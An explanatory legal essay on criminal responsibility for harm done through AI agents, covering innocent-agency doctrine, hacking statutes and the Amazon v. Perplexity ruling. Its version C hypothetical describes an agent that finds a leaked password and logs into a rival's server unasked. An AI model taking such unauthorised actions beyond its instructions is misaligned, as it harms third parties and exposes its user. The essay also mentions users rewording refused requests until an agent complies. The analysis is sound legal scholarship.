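# Criminal responsibility for harm done through AI agents

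## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what must be proved against them?

When does a person who sets an AI agent to work commit a crime through what the agent does? An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. Most people use agents to write software or run errands, but some use them to break into computers or defraud strangers. Because the agent chooses the steps, the person who gave it the goal may not have typed the command that did the damage, or even known about it.

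The agent cannot be the defendant. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that current agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that the programs are not the responsible actors. A prosecutor therefore needs a human being or a company to charge. Criminal law has old rules for people who commit crimes through others, but whether those rules fit software is disputed. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to get into a computer illegally, and mentions the use of AI agents to do so. The order creates no new offence, so prosecutors have to use existing statutes, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking.

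One example will serve throughout. A sales manager has an AI agent on his work computer and gives it one of three instructions.

- Version A: he tells the agent to break into a rival's server and copy the customer list. It does.
- Version B: he tells the agent to get the rival's customer list and says he does not care how. The agent breaks in and copies it.
- Version C: he asks for a list of the rival's customers compiled from public sources. During the search the agent comes across a leaked password, logs in to the rival's server unasked and copies the list.

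The rival loses the same data each time.

### What the agent does between instruction and result

A coding agent works on files and runs commands on the user's computer. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the model gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats until the task is complete. Told only to "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Each result informs the next choice, and the agent can chain dozens of actions. Users don't need to say which files to read or which commands to run, and Anthropic advises them to delegate rather than dictate. The agent can run any command the user could run from the terminal, which would include logging in to somebody else's server.

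Browsing agents do similar work on web pages. The extension described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* reads a page, then clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. Newer personal agents need even less prompting. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes "dots" as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. For example, a dot may notice that a television the user bought has since become cheaper, check the shop's policy and start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. Version C differs little from this normal use, except that the stored password belongs to someone else.

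How Claude Code stores and summarizes its sessions will matter to anyone trying to prove a case. It saves every message, tool use and result in a plain-text file on the user's machine, so a record may exist of steps that nobody watched. It also condenses long sessions into summaries, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost when it does. If a manager tells the agent to use "public sources only", it may end up working without that instruction even though he never withdrew it. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a separate file.

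### Who sets the goal, the permissions and the safeguards

Several parties shape what an AI agent does, and one person or company can hold more than one role. Someone running an agent on a private laptop is both its user and its operator, and a laboratory testing its own model is also its operator.

| Role | In the example | What they set |
|---|---|---|
| User: gives the agent its goal or instructions | The sales manager | The goal, and usually how often the agent must stop for approval |
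| Operator: runs the agent | The manager's employer | The accounts, sites and tools within the agent's reach |
| Provider: supplies the model or agent to users | The firm that sells the agent | The approval modes on offer, automatic checks, and actions barred outright |
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | Often the provider, sometimes another firm | How the model responds to harmful requests |

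Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* illustrates the split. A user picks one of three modes. In manual mode, the agent waits for approval. In automatic mode, it reviews each action for safety and blocks what it judges unsafe. In "Skip all approvals" mode, it does not pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically. Company administrators can confine the agent to approved sites. In every mode, Anthropic bars some actions, such as creating accounts, and requires the user's explicit permission before the agent enters potentially sensitive information into a website. If that permission rule covers a password and works as described, the agent in version C would have stopped to ask, and the manager would have made the decision himself when he clicked.

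OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, divides the work in much the same way. The company sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Developers" here means the businesses that build on the model, listed in the table as operators or providers. Anthropic sells these businesses a similar component. Its *Agent loop* explains how a firm can embed the coding agent's loop in its own product and control the tools, permissions and cost limits.

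When control is spread like this, a prosecutor has a choice of defendants but may have trouble making a case against any of them. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, list the people who built, programmed, supervised or used a robot, and call a diffusion of responsibility among them "almost impossible to avoid". *Operational Agency* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the person closest to the harm will take the blame. It cites the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018, where prosecutors saw no basis for charging the corporation and charged the safety driver instead. But a streaming device had distracted the driver at the time of the crash, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers. Prosecutors therefore had a personal failing to point to, which makes the case weaker evidence for that concern.

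### The parts of a criminal case

A prosecutor generally has to prove a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call *actus reus* and *mens rea*. The act is the defendant's conduct, or sometimes a failure to act. Many crimes also require a result, such as a death in homicide. The prosecutor must then prove causation, which means that the result would not have happened without the conduct and that the link between them is close enough to count legally. A later act or event that breaks this link is called an intervening act.

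Hacking offences put more weight on the conduct. The CFAA provision closest to the example covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information. The manager did not personally access a computer, so in all three versions prosecutors would need an argument to establish even the first element, access.

The mental states run from the most blameworthy to the least.

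A person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about or, in many courts, if they are virtually certain that it will follow. Knowledge means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. As Just Security notes, the defendant usually need not know that the conduct is unlawful. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts, which is called wilful blindness.

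Recklessness means going ahead despite being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk. In civil-law systems such as Germany's, conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. The two overlap but have different legal consequences. A German court treats conditional intent as a form of intent, which is enough for most intentional crimes. A driver who sees the danger but seriously trusts that all will go well lacks conditional intent and is only negligent under German law, although an English lawyer might well call him reckless.

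Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not the defendant noticed the risk. That standard is difficult to set for new machines, because a court must find out what could have been done better technically and, as Gless and Whalen-Bridge add, decide how much caution society may demand of an innovative product. In the example, proving negligence may not help the prosecutor, because hacking and fraud statutes generally require more than negligence.

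Criminal liability for harm done through an AI agent often depends on a person's state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines scenarios in which agents plan crimes and hire people to carry out parts of them. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the paper covers twenty combinations of actor and scenario. Only one, a user deliberately prompting a crime, produces direct criminal liability. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or risked.

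The remaining distinction is between a principal, who commits the offence, and an accessory, who helps or encourages someone else to commit it. In US law an accessory must act with the purpose that the crime succeed, and knowledge alone is not enough. Just Security illustrates this with two companies. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and several of its officers pleaded guilty to, or were found guilty of, offences that required a similar purpose. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and the Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial. A provider that sells the same agent to every customer looks much more like FedEx.

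Krook would hold the manager, a user who orders an AI to commit a crime, liable as an accessory or a conspirator. But an accessory needs a principal, and the agent commits no crime because it has no legal personality. The common law doctrine of innocent agency may solve this problem, since it treats someone who uses a guiltless person to commit a crime as the principal. Krook also suggests that a user is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. English law once applied this rule to accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

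### What a prosecutor has in each version

In version A, the manager's state of mind is the easier part to prove. The instruction names the crime, and the log, if he has not deleted it, records both his words and the agent's commands. The prosecutor must still show that he typed the instruction. A commercial model might well refuse such a request at first, but if the manager reworded it until the agent complied, that would be further evidence against him. It is harder to explain why the access counts as his act, because he wrote only the instruction, while the agent found the weakness and chose the way in. Gless and Whalen-Bridge see no difficulty where a person uses a robot to commit a crime, because they regard the robot as a tool and think it does not matter whether the tool is a gun or has some features of intelligence. It is less obvious whether that holds for a tool that works out its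 own method.

In Version B, the prosecutor can point to a motive, since the defendant wanted the list, and to an instruction, "I don't care how", that is broad enough to cover a break-in. It is much harder to show what he had in mind when he said it. There are lawful ways to learn who a rival's customers are, and the defence will say that the phrase is office talk for "spare me the details". A prosecutor would look at the circumstances, such as whether he had chosen to skip all approvals or had seen the agent break rules before. Published warnings may help the prosecutor a little. OpenAI tells users to avoid vague, open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", but the advice is about protecting the user's own data, and someone who read it would not have learned that an agent might hack a competitor.

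The legal system could matter here too. The CFAA requires intentional access, while a German prosecutor could try to show that the manager foresaw a possible break-in and accepted it. His indifference comes closer to meeting the German test, but he would not meet it if he never thought about a break-in.

In version C, the intrusion itself is simple to prove. The password was leaked, the rival had given nobody permission, and the log may show when the login happened. But very little ties the manager to the crime, because he asked for something lawful and named lawful sources. Krook finds neither user nor developer liable in a case of this type, which the literature calls a responsibility gap. A prosecutor could still examine the permissions the manager gave, any warnings he had ignored and, above all, what he did next. If he opened the file, saw where it came from and began telephoning the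 rival's customers, he acted knowingly, though that is a different offence from the break-in. If he deleted the file and telephoned the rival, he can be blamed only for the earlier settings. A case against his employer or the provider has the same problem, unless somebody there had already seen the agent log in with passwords it had found.

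## How can someone commit a crime through another person?

Suppose the sales manager had used a trainee instead of an AI agent. He hands her a password, tells her that the rival has agreed to share its customer list and asks her to download it. She believes him and logs in. She is not guilty of hacking, because she thinks she has permission. The manager never touches the rival's server, and he can't be her accessory if she is innocent. He goes free unless a court can treat her login as his own act or relax the rules on accessories.

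### Innocent agents in English law

In English law the trainee is an innocent agent and the manager is the principal. Someone who sends a courier to deliver a parcel without telling him that it contains a bomb is also a principal. Children under ten, the age of criminal responsibility in England, are innocent agents too. The Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, describes a man who telephones a nine-year-old staying with his grandmother and promises him a present if he steals her video recorder (*Participating in Crime*, 2007). The boy can't find one and takes a digital radio instead. In the Commission's view the caller is guilty of theft, because he wanted the boy to steal and the boy did. If the boy had set fire to the house in annoyance, the caller would not be guilty of arson.

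The doctrine grew out of poisoning cases. *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) describes one from 1575, in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. In 1840 a mother gave her baby's nurse laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse put it away unused, but her young son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though the poison did not reach the baby in the way she had planned.

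Courts had a procedural reason for calling these defendants principals. Before 1826, when Parliament abolished the rule, a prosecutor could not charge an accessory until a court had convicted the principal. An innocent intermediary could not be convicted, so the court had to convict the poisoner as a principal or let the poisoner go.

Alldridge argues that the poisoning cases never needed a special doctrine. Murder is a result crime, meaning that the law forbids causing death by any means, and the poisoner caused the death. Conduct crimes such as theft and burglary are harder, because the intermediary performs the forbidden act. When Fagin in *Oliver Twist* sends small boys out to steal handkerchiefs, an indictment for taking them accuses him of something he did not do. Theft also requires a dishonest mind at the moment of taking, and Fagin may be asleep by then. Alldridge would convict him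 of procuring the thefts instead. The Law Commission prefers to call him a principal and to write the doctrine into a statute. The manager's case raises this dispute because the hacking offence forbids gaining access, and it was the trainee who gained it.

Under the Commission's draft, which stays close to the common law, the defendant must intend to make someone do the forbidden act, cause them to do it, and have the state of mind that the offence requires. A father who forgets a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table does not act through the seven-year-old who fires it at the postman, though his own carelessness with the gun may still make him guilty of manslaughter through gross negligence. A father who urges on his nine-year-old son does not cause the attack if the boy had already decided to hit another child. A parent who sends a six-year-old out with money for milk is not a thief if the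 child takes the carton without paying.

### Cogan and Leak

The Court of Appeal extended the doctrine much further in *R v Cogan and Leak*, decided in 1975 and reported in 1976. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife and led him to think that she consented. She did not consent, and according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, she sobbed throughout. The trial court convicted Cogan of rape because his belief in her consent was unreasonable, and convicted Leak of aiding and abetting him. The House of Lords then ruled in *R v Morgan* that a genuine belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable. Cogan's conviction could therefore not stand, and Leak argued that there was no longer any rape he could have aided.

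The court rejected his argument. As the case note *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975) records, the judges held that intercourse without the wife's consent was the guilty act, whatever Cogan believed. Leak had procured that act with a guilty mind, because he had persuaded Cogan to "use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act". The judges added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as a principal who acted through an innocent agent. A husband could not then, in law, rape a wife he lived with, but the judges held that this did not prevent the charge, because the law presumed her consent only to intercourse with her husband, not with a friend he brought home.

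Few critics wanted Leak to go free, but many disliked the remark about innocent agency. Alldridge points out that an indictment of Leak as a principal would have had to allege that he had intercourse with his wife. He had not, and in 1975 doing so would not have been a crime. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom the Law Commission quotes, called this reading a "violent wrench of the English language". It would also let a court convict a woman of rape as a principal, although the law defines the offence as one that only a man can perform.

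Sanford Kadish, an American criminal lawyer, attacked the other ground of the decision. He reasoned that if Cogan committed no offence, then he did nothing the law prohibited, and Leak procured nothing criminal. Alldridge replies that an excuse protects the person who has it without making the act lawful. Leak's wife was entitled to fight Cogan off, which would make little sense if his act had been lawful. On this view, Leak is an accessory to a wrongful act, and the court does not need the fiction that Cogan's body was Leak's.

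Later changes in the law have removed some of the difficulty. The House of Lords held in *R v R* (1991), summarised by vLex, that a husband can be guilty of raping his wife. Since the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a belief in consent must also be reasonable, so Cogan would probably be guilty today and Leak an ordinary accessory. The problem would return if a husband's deception made his friend's belief reasonable.

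### Four versions of the rule

Legislators have written the rule down in different ways, and the wording decides who or what can stand between the defendant and the crime.

| Provision | Key words | Must the intermediary be a person? | Can the intermediary be guilty too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), US federal law | "causes an act to be done" | Not on the wording | Yes |
| Model Penal Code § 2.06(2)(a) | "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" | Yes | Not of the same offence |
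| German Criminal Code § 25(1) | "through another" | Yes, on the usual reading | In some cases |
| Rome Statute art. 25(3)(a) | "through another person" | Yes | Yes |

The federal provision, printed in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another". It does not specify who or what must carry out the act. The revisers' notes explain that Congress wanted to reach defendants who work through an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and an instrumentality need not be human. Federal judges, however, often describe the defendant as causing "another person" to act, as in several decisions quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020). The intermediaries in its examples are human, such as a clerk in a driving-licence office,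 so the phrase may only reflect the facts of those cases. Courts also hold that the defendant must cause the act deliberately and have whatever intent the underlying offence requires.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute adopted in 1962, influenced 34 new state codes over the next two decades. Its rule on committing a crime through someone else makes the defendant accountable for the conduct of "another person" who is "innocent or irresponsible", and both phrases require the intermediary to be a person. UNODC's *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity* shows that the Marshall Islands borrowed this language almost word for word. The Code's definitions, reproduced in Open Casebook's *MPC Excerpts*, narrow the rule further by defining an "act" as a bodily movement and including the accompanying state of mind in "conduct".

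The Model Penal Code reaches further than the English proposal in one respect, because the defendant needs only the kind of fault that the offence itself requires, which for some homicides is recklessness or negligence. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the father with the shotgun caused his son's act and is accountable for it. The Code still requires causation, and it states openly a requirement that the common law left implicit, according to vLex's *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, from a treatise on criminal law.

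States that use the formula must decide who counts as innocent. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person* includes anyone who is not guilty because of legal incapacity, ignorance of what is happening, or any other factor that rules out the required state of mind. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Behavior of another* (2016) adds people who act under duress. Both definitions would cover the trainee.

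*Individual criminal responsibility*, a page hosted by the University of Nottingham, translates section 25(1) of the German criminal code as applying to a person who commits an offence "himself or through another". The English wording does not specify what "another" refers to, but the German wording, *durch einen anderen*, ordinarily means through another human being. Neither version requires the intermediary to be innocent.

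The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, explicitly covers crimes committed "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" (quoted in Coco, 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*). A leader can thus commit a war crime through a soldier who is also guilty of it.

### Control over the act

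German lawyers treat the person in the background as a principal if that person has control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). The intermediary's innocence cannot be the test if the intermediary can be guilty too. *The Indirect Perpetrator in Criminal Law*, a doctoral thesis from Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania, contrasts the control theory with an older one under which the principal is whoever physically carries out the offence. Under the older theory, treating someone who commits a crime through another person as a principal is a legal fiction. Under the control theory, the principal is the central figure, who decides whether and how the offence happens. This is usually the person who carries it out, but someone else can take over that role by dominating that person's will.

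The trainee acts in **error**. She decides to download a file that she believes the rival has offered, and only the manager knows that he is having a list stolen. The thesis treats control as a question of fact, so a person who doesn't understand what she is doing isn't in control of it, even if she was careless not to notice. The mistake must affect her understanding of the offence. A trainee who knows she is breaking in, and is wrong only about what the manager will do with the list, still controls the break-in.

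English law reaches a similar result when the intermediary is partly to blame. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a man gives another man a gun loaded with live bullets, says they are blanks and encourages him to frighten someone with it. The shooter, who knows that the victim has a serious heart condition, is guilty of manslaughter because even a blank would have been dangerous. The man who lied about the bullets can be guilty of murder.

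**Coercion** depends on a legal standard, which is whether the pressure was so great that the law no longer expects people to resist it. A threat to dismiss the trainee would hardly be enough, but a threat to cut off her child's fingers would. Legal systems disagree about how to classify the person who made the threat. The control theory and Colorado's statute treat him as a principal. The Law Commission would keep him as an accessory because, in its view, a coerced person knows exactly what she is doing and isn't a wholly innocent agent.

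**Incapacity** covers children below the age of criminal responsibility and people whom the law treats as insane. They may understand that they are taking a handkerchief, but the law does not hold them responsible for the decision, so the person who sends them is in control.

The thesis adds intermediaries who act lawfully, a less obvious group. For example, someone might trick a man into attacking an armed householder, who then shoots him dead in self-defence. Nobody can be an accessory to a lawful killing, so the schemer escapes liability unless the law treats him as a principal. Alldridge reaches the same result through causation, using the example of a witness whose lies lead to an innocent man's execution. The theory's most disputed extension covers leaders who control an organised apparatus and rely on its hierarchy to carry out their orders.

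### Perpetrator, instigator or helper?

If the manager tells the trainee the truth and offers her a share of the commission, she can be the principal herself. Under the thesis's test, the person who acts is the principal if she has freely and knowingly made the criminal plan her own. In that case, the manager is an instigator if he gave her the idea, or an aider if she had already decided to break in and he only supplied the password.

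Under English law, a person can be liable for a crime that they "aid, abet, counsel or procure" another to commit. Someone who aids or encourages a crime is liable even if it would have happened anyway, while procuring requires a causal link. Causing the crime does not always make the procurer a principal. For example, someone who secretly puts vodka in a driver's soft drink causes the driver to commit the offence of driving with excess alcohol, which requires no fault. The driver is still the principal, and the person who added the vodka is a secondary party.

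Whether someone is a principal or an accessory often makes no difference to the maximum sentence. English and US federal law allow a court to punish an accessory as a principal. The German code gives an instigator the same sentencing range as the principal, though it requires a lower one for an aider. An English jury sometimes doesn't have to decide which role a defendant played. In an 1846 case, two men encouraged each other to race their carts, and one of the carts killed a pedestrian. The prosecution couldn't prove whose cart it was, but each man was guilty either as the driver or as the one who had encouraged him.

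The label does change what prosecutors must prove. Under section 2(a) of the US provision, which covers aiding, someone other than the defendant must also be guilty, although the Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors need not name or convict that person. The aider must also know of the offence in advance. Section 2(b) can apply when the defendant is the only guilty person, so it suits a case with a deceived trainee. In international law, being labelled a perpetrator also carries blame in itself because, in Coco's account, the term identifies the person most responsible for the crime.

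### Where the doctrine stops

Only certain people can commit some offences. A bachelor might persuade a married man that his estranged wife is dead and encourage him to marry again. The husband is not guilty of bigamy if he reasonably believed the story, and the bachelor cannot commit bigamy as a principal because he has no wife. In 1951 Congress added the words "or another" to section 2(b) in order, according to a Senate report, to reach defendants who could not have committed the offence themselves. The Law Commission's draft would do the same for England.

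Other offences seem to require the defendant's own body. Rape is the usual example, but the difficulty can arise with any offence defined by an active verb. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), a man sent his dog onto someone else's land, and an English court held that he had not himself entered it or been upon it. Alldridge concludes that a person who trains a monkey to burgle houses is not a burglar either, although leading textbooks disagree. Kadish and the English scholar Andrew Ashworth regard such limits as accidents of language, because the person in the background is no less to blame. Alldridge answers that people are entitled to a warning in words they can understand before the state punishes them, and that Parliament should repair a badly drafted offence. For the manager, the argument would be about the verb "access". Most people would probably accept that he had accessed a file if his assistant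 opened it for him, so "access" covers acts done through others more easily than "enter" does. An American prosecutor could avoid the argument by using section 2(b), under which it is enough that the manager caused the access.

The doctrine also does not apply when the intermediary knows the facts and acts freely. The Law Commission describes a host who keeps refilling a guest's wine glass, hoping the guest will drive home drunk and lose his licence. When the guest does so, the host has encouraged the offence but not caused it, because the guest knew what he was drinking. English lawyers often treat a free and informed act as breaking the causal link as well. If the trainee discovers the truth before she logs in and goes ahead anyway, the manager is no longer a principal in English law, though he may still be guilty as an accessory.

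US federal law is less demanding, because section 2(b) applies even when the intermediary is also guilty. In *United States v. Lee* (2010), the defendant had set out to get a licensing office to issue him a fraudulent licence. The appeals court held that it didn't matter whether the clerk who produced it was innocent or shared his criminal intent.

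## Can an AI agent be that other person?

If the manager in version A tells an AI agent, instead of the trainee, to break into the rival's server, he is again the obvious person to charge, because the agent cannot be guilty. Most writers would convict him as a principal, but they disagree about why. Some say he acted through the agent, much as he would have acted through the trainee. Others say he hacked the server himself, using the agent as a tool.

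### The agent as an innocent agent

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, gave the first view its best-known form in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). The first of his three models of liability, perpetration via another, treats the AI system like a young child or a person with a serious mental illness. The system does the forbidden act but has no guilty mind, so the person who programmed or used it is held liable. Under this model, a programmer who writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night is guilty of arson.

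Hallevy's second model covers programmers and users who did not intend a crime but should have foreseen one as a natural and probable consequence of the system's work. The third would make the AI system itself criminally liable. Only the first model treats the system as an intermediary, and Hallevy does not apply it when the system decides to commit an offense based on its own experience or knowledge. Version A seems to stay within that limit, because the manager decided on the crime and left only the method to the agent, but Version C does not.

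Hallevy gives a burglar's screwdriver and a dog that attacks on its master's order the same legal status, because the break-in and the bite are both the human's acts. He still applies the doctrine about human intermediaries to AI, because an AI system can follow complicated orders, which a screwdriver or a dog can't.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch make a similar comparison in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An adult who sends a small child to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery, and Abbott and Sarch would treat someone who programs an AI system to break the law in much the same way. Coco cites them alongside several scholars of autonomous weapons, including Jens David Ohlin and Marco Sassòli, who have likened an AI system to an innocent agent or another instrument of crime.

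The comparison is attractive because an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, picks its own steps and keeps working while the manager is asleep, which makes it more like a trainee than a tool. The doctrine also has limits, since the Law Commission's caller was responsible for the stolen radio but would not have been for arson. A court could start from those limits when deciding how far an agent can stray before its user stops being responsible.

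### Coco's objection

The Rome Statute's phrase "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" might seem to fit an autonomous weapon, which is never criminally responsible. Coco tests this reading on the case of a general who sends such a weapon into a city, knowing it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. If the phrase extends to machines, the general may have committed a war crime through the weapon.

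Coco concedes that someone could read the words this way, but he rejects that reading because an AI system "is not (yet, at least) technically a person". The phrase makes the other person's guilt irrelevant, but it still requires another person. He adds that an AI system is an actual instrument, not something used like one, so whoever uses it to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator, like someone who pulls a trigger.

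The older doctrine treats the trainee like an instrument so that a court can attribute her login to the manager. The login would normally count as her own act, because she is an adult who chose to log in. With software, the court has no other author to rule out. American agency law, the civil law on people who act for others, also treats programs as instruments. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

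Coco's own example of direct perpetration is less clear-cut. A cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals and shelters, and the enemy's soldiers deploy the system without knowing this. The specialist has therefore used deceived people as well as a machine, and Sassòli, as Coco acknowledges, classes the case as indirect perpetration. Coco must also assume that corrupting data can count as an "attack", since the war crime consists of attacking civilians. If it cannot, a prosecutor would want to attribute the soldiers' strike, which plainly was an attack, to the specialist.

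### Does the choice matter?

Coco thinks the distinction has few consequences, because the human is a perpetrator either way. He is largely right under the Rome Statute, because the same sub-paragraph covers crimes that people commit as individuals and crimes they commit through others.

The choice matters more under national law. In some jurisdictions, such as Model Penal Code states and Germany, the intermediary must be a person. If a prosecutor there charged the manager with acting through an innocent agent, the manager could argue that no other person was involved. Charging him as a direct perpetrator avoids this problem.

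In England the label could also affect what the prosecutor has to prove about the defendant's state of mind. The Law Commission's draft always requires intent from someone who acts through an innocent agent, whereas someone who uses a tool need only have the fault that the offence itself requires. Suppose a man sets a robot to clear brambles along a boundary, knowing that it may cut down his neighbour's young trees. Criminal damage can be committed recklessly, so he may well be guilty if the robot is his tool. If a court treated the robot as an innocent agent, he could argue that he didn't intend it to damage the trees.

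For hacking, the verb in the offence makes most of the difference. Calling the dog in *Pratt v Martin* an instrument would not have meant that its owner had entered the land. Parliament avoided this difficulty in the basic British hacking offence, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which punishes a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it.

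Under this wording, the forbidden conduct is making any computer do something with the intention of breaking into one. When the manager in version A sends his instruction, his computer transmits it and, with most commercial agents, the provider's server processes it. He has made both computers perform a function, and he already has the required intent and knowledge, so he has arguably committed the offence before the agent finds the rival's server. Read literally, section 1 might cover him even if the model refused. A court might hesitate to go that far, but in version A the prosecutor does not have to explain how the agent's later choices count as the manager's acts. Section 3 of the Act, on impairing computers, is similarly broad because it defines doing an act to include causing one.

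German law is nearly as easy to apply. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes anyone who obtains unauthorised access to protected data, for himself or someone else, by getting past the protection. A person can obtain access by using a tool as well as by hand.

The CFAA provision closest to the example is narrower, because it punishes whoever "accesses" a computer. Another CFAA offence covers someone who knowingly "causes" the transmission of a program or command and intentionally damages a computer as a result. But copying a customer list doesn't damage the server, so a prosecutor in version A would have to rely on the "accesses" provision.

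### Amazon and the Comet browser

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered that argument in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. Comet's distinguishing feature is an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on sites such as Amazon when the user asks (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026).

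The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon, and the court decided the appeal on the basis of this arrangement.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to signal when the Assistant was active through a user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleged that Comet passed itself off as Chrome. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, tried to block the Assistant and, in November 2025, sued under the CFAA and the equivalent California statute.

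On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, that barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In her view, the shoppers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company needed Facebook's permission as well as its users' to keep using Facebook's computers. The order never took effect. A week later, the appeals court put it on hold while considering the case (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

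### Why the court said that the user accesses the site

The three-judge panel threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The panel adopted that definition and asked who had entered Amazon's computers.

According to the law firm WSGR, the panel reasoned that Perplexity had not itself entered Amazon's servers, because its own servers did not communicate directly with them. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers played an active part, since they sent the Assistant instructions on what to do inside password-protected accounts. The panel was not persuaded that this meant Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to get in. In its view, receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves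 amount to entry, and the person who accessed Amazon was the shopper, with the Assistant's help.

The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read "whoever" as referring to a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's statement that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel cited a dictionary and a statutory definition that includes individuals, corporations and other associations. Congress wrote that definition for the federal firearms laws, but its general definition of "whoever" is much the same, so the choice probably made no difference.

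Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) asks whether the distinction between tool and person will survive as agents become more autonomous. The distinction will probably survive as a reading of "whoever", because the word covers corporations only because Congress included them, and software would not come within it by becoming more capable. Autonomy threatens a different part of the reasoning, the claim that the user is the one who accesses the system. The panel observed that the Assistant could not operate entirely on its own, because it needed the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. A court may find it harder to say that the user accessed a system if the user did not know the agent would access it.

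The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA creates both crimes and civil claims, so the rule applied even though nobody was facing prosecution. The panel reasoned that if Perplexity were the one breaking in, customers who asked its agent to shop could be conspirators or accomplices, and it doubted that Congress had wanted that.

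Earlier cases were of limited help. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that the company accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers, while the Assistant did more.

California's statute should have been the harder one for Perplexity. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it, and it defines access to include "causing input to" a computer's functions. That comes close to the British wording. But the panel thought the question was still who had accessed Amazon or caused the access, and it again answered that the user had. This seems rather quick, given that Perplexity's servers were directing where the Assistant went. A statute that punishes causing access makes it easier to hold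 the person who gave the order responsible, but it leaves open how a court should treat a company that also helped to cause the access.

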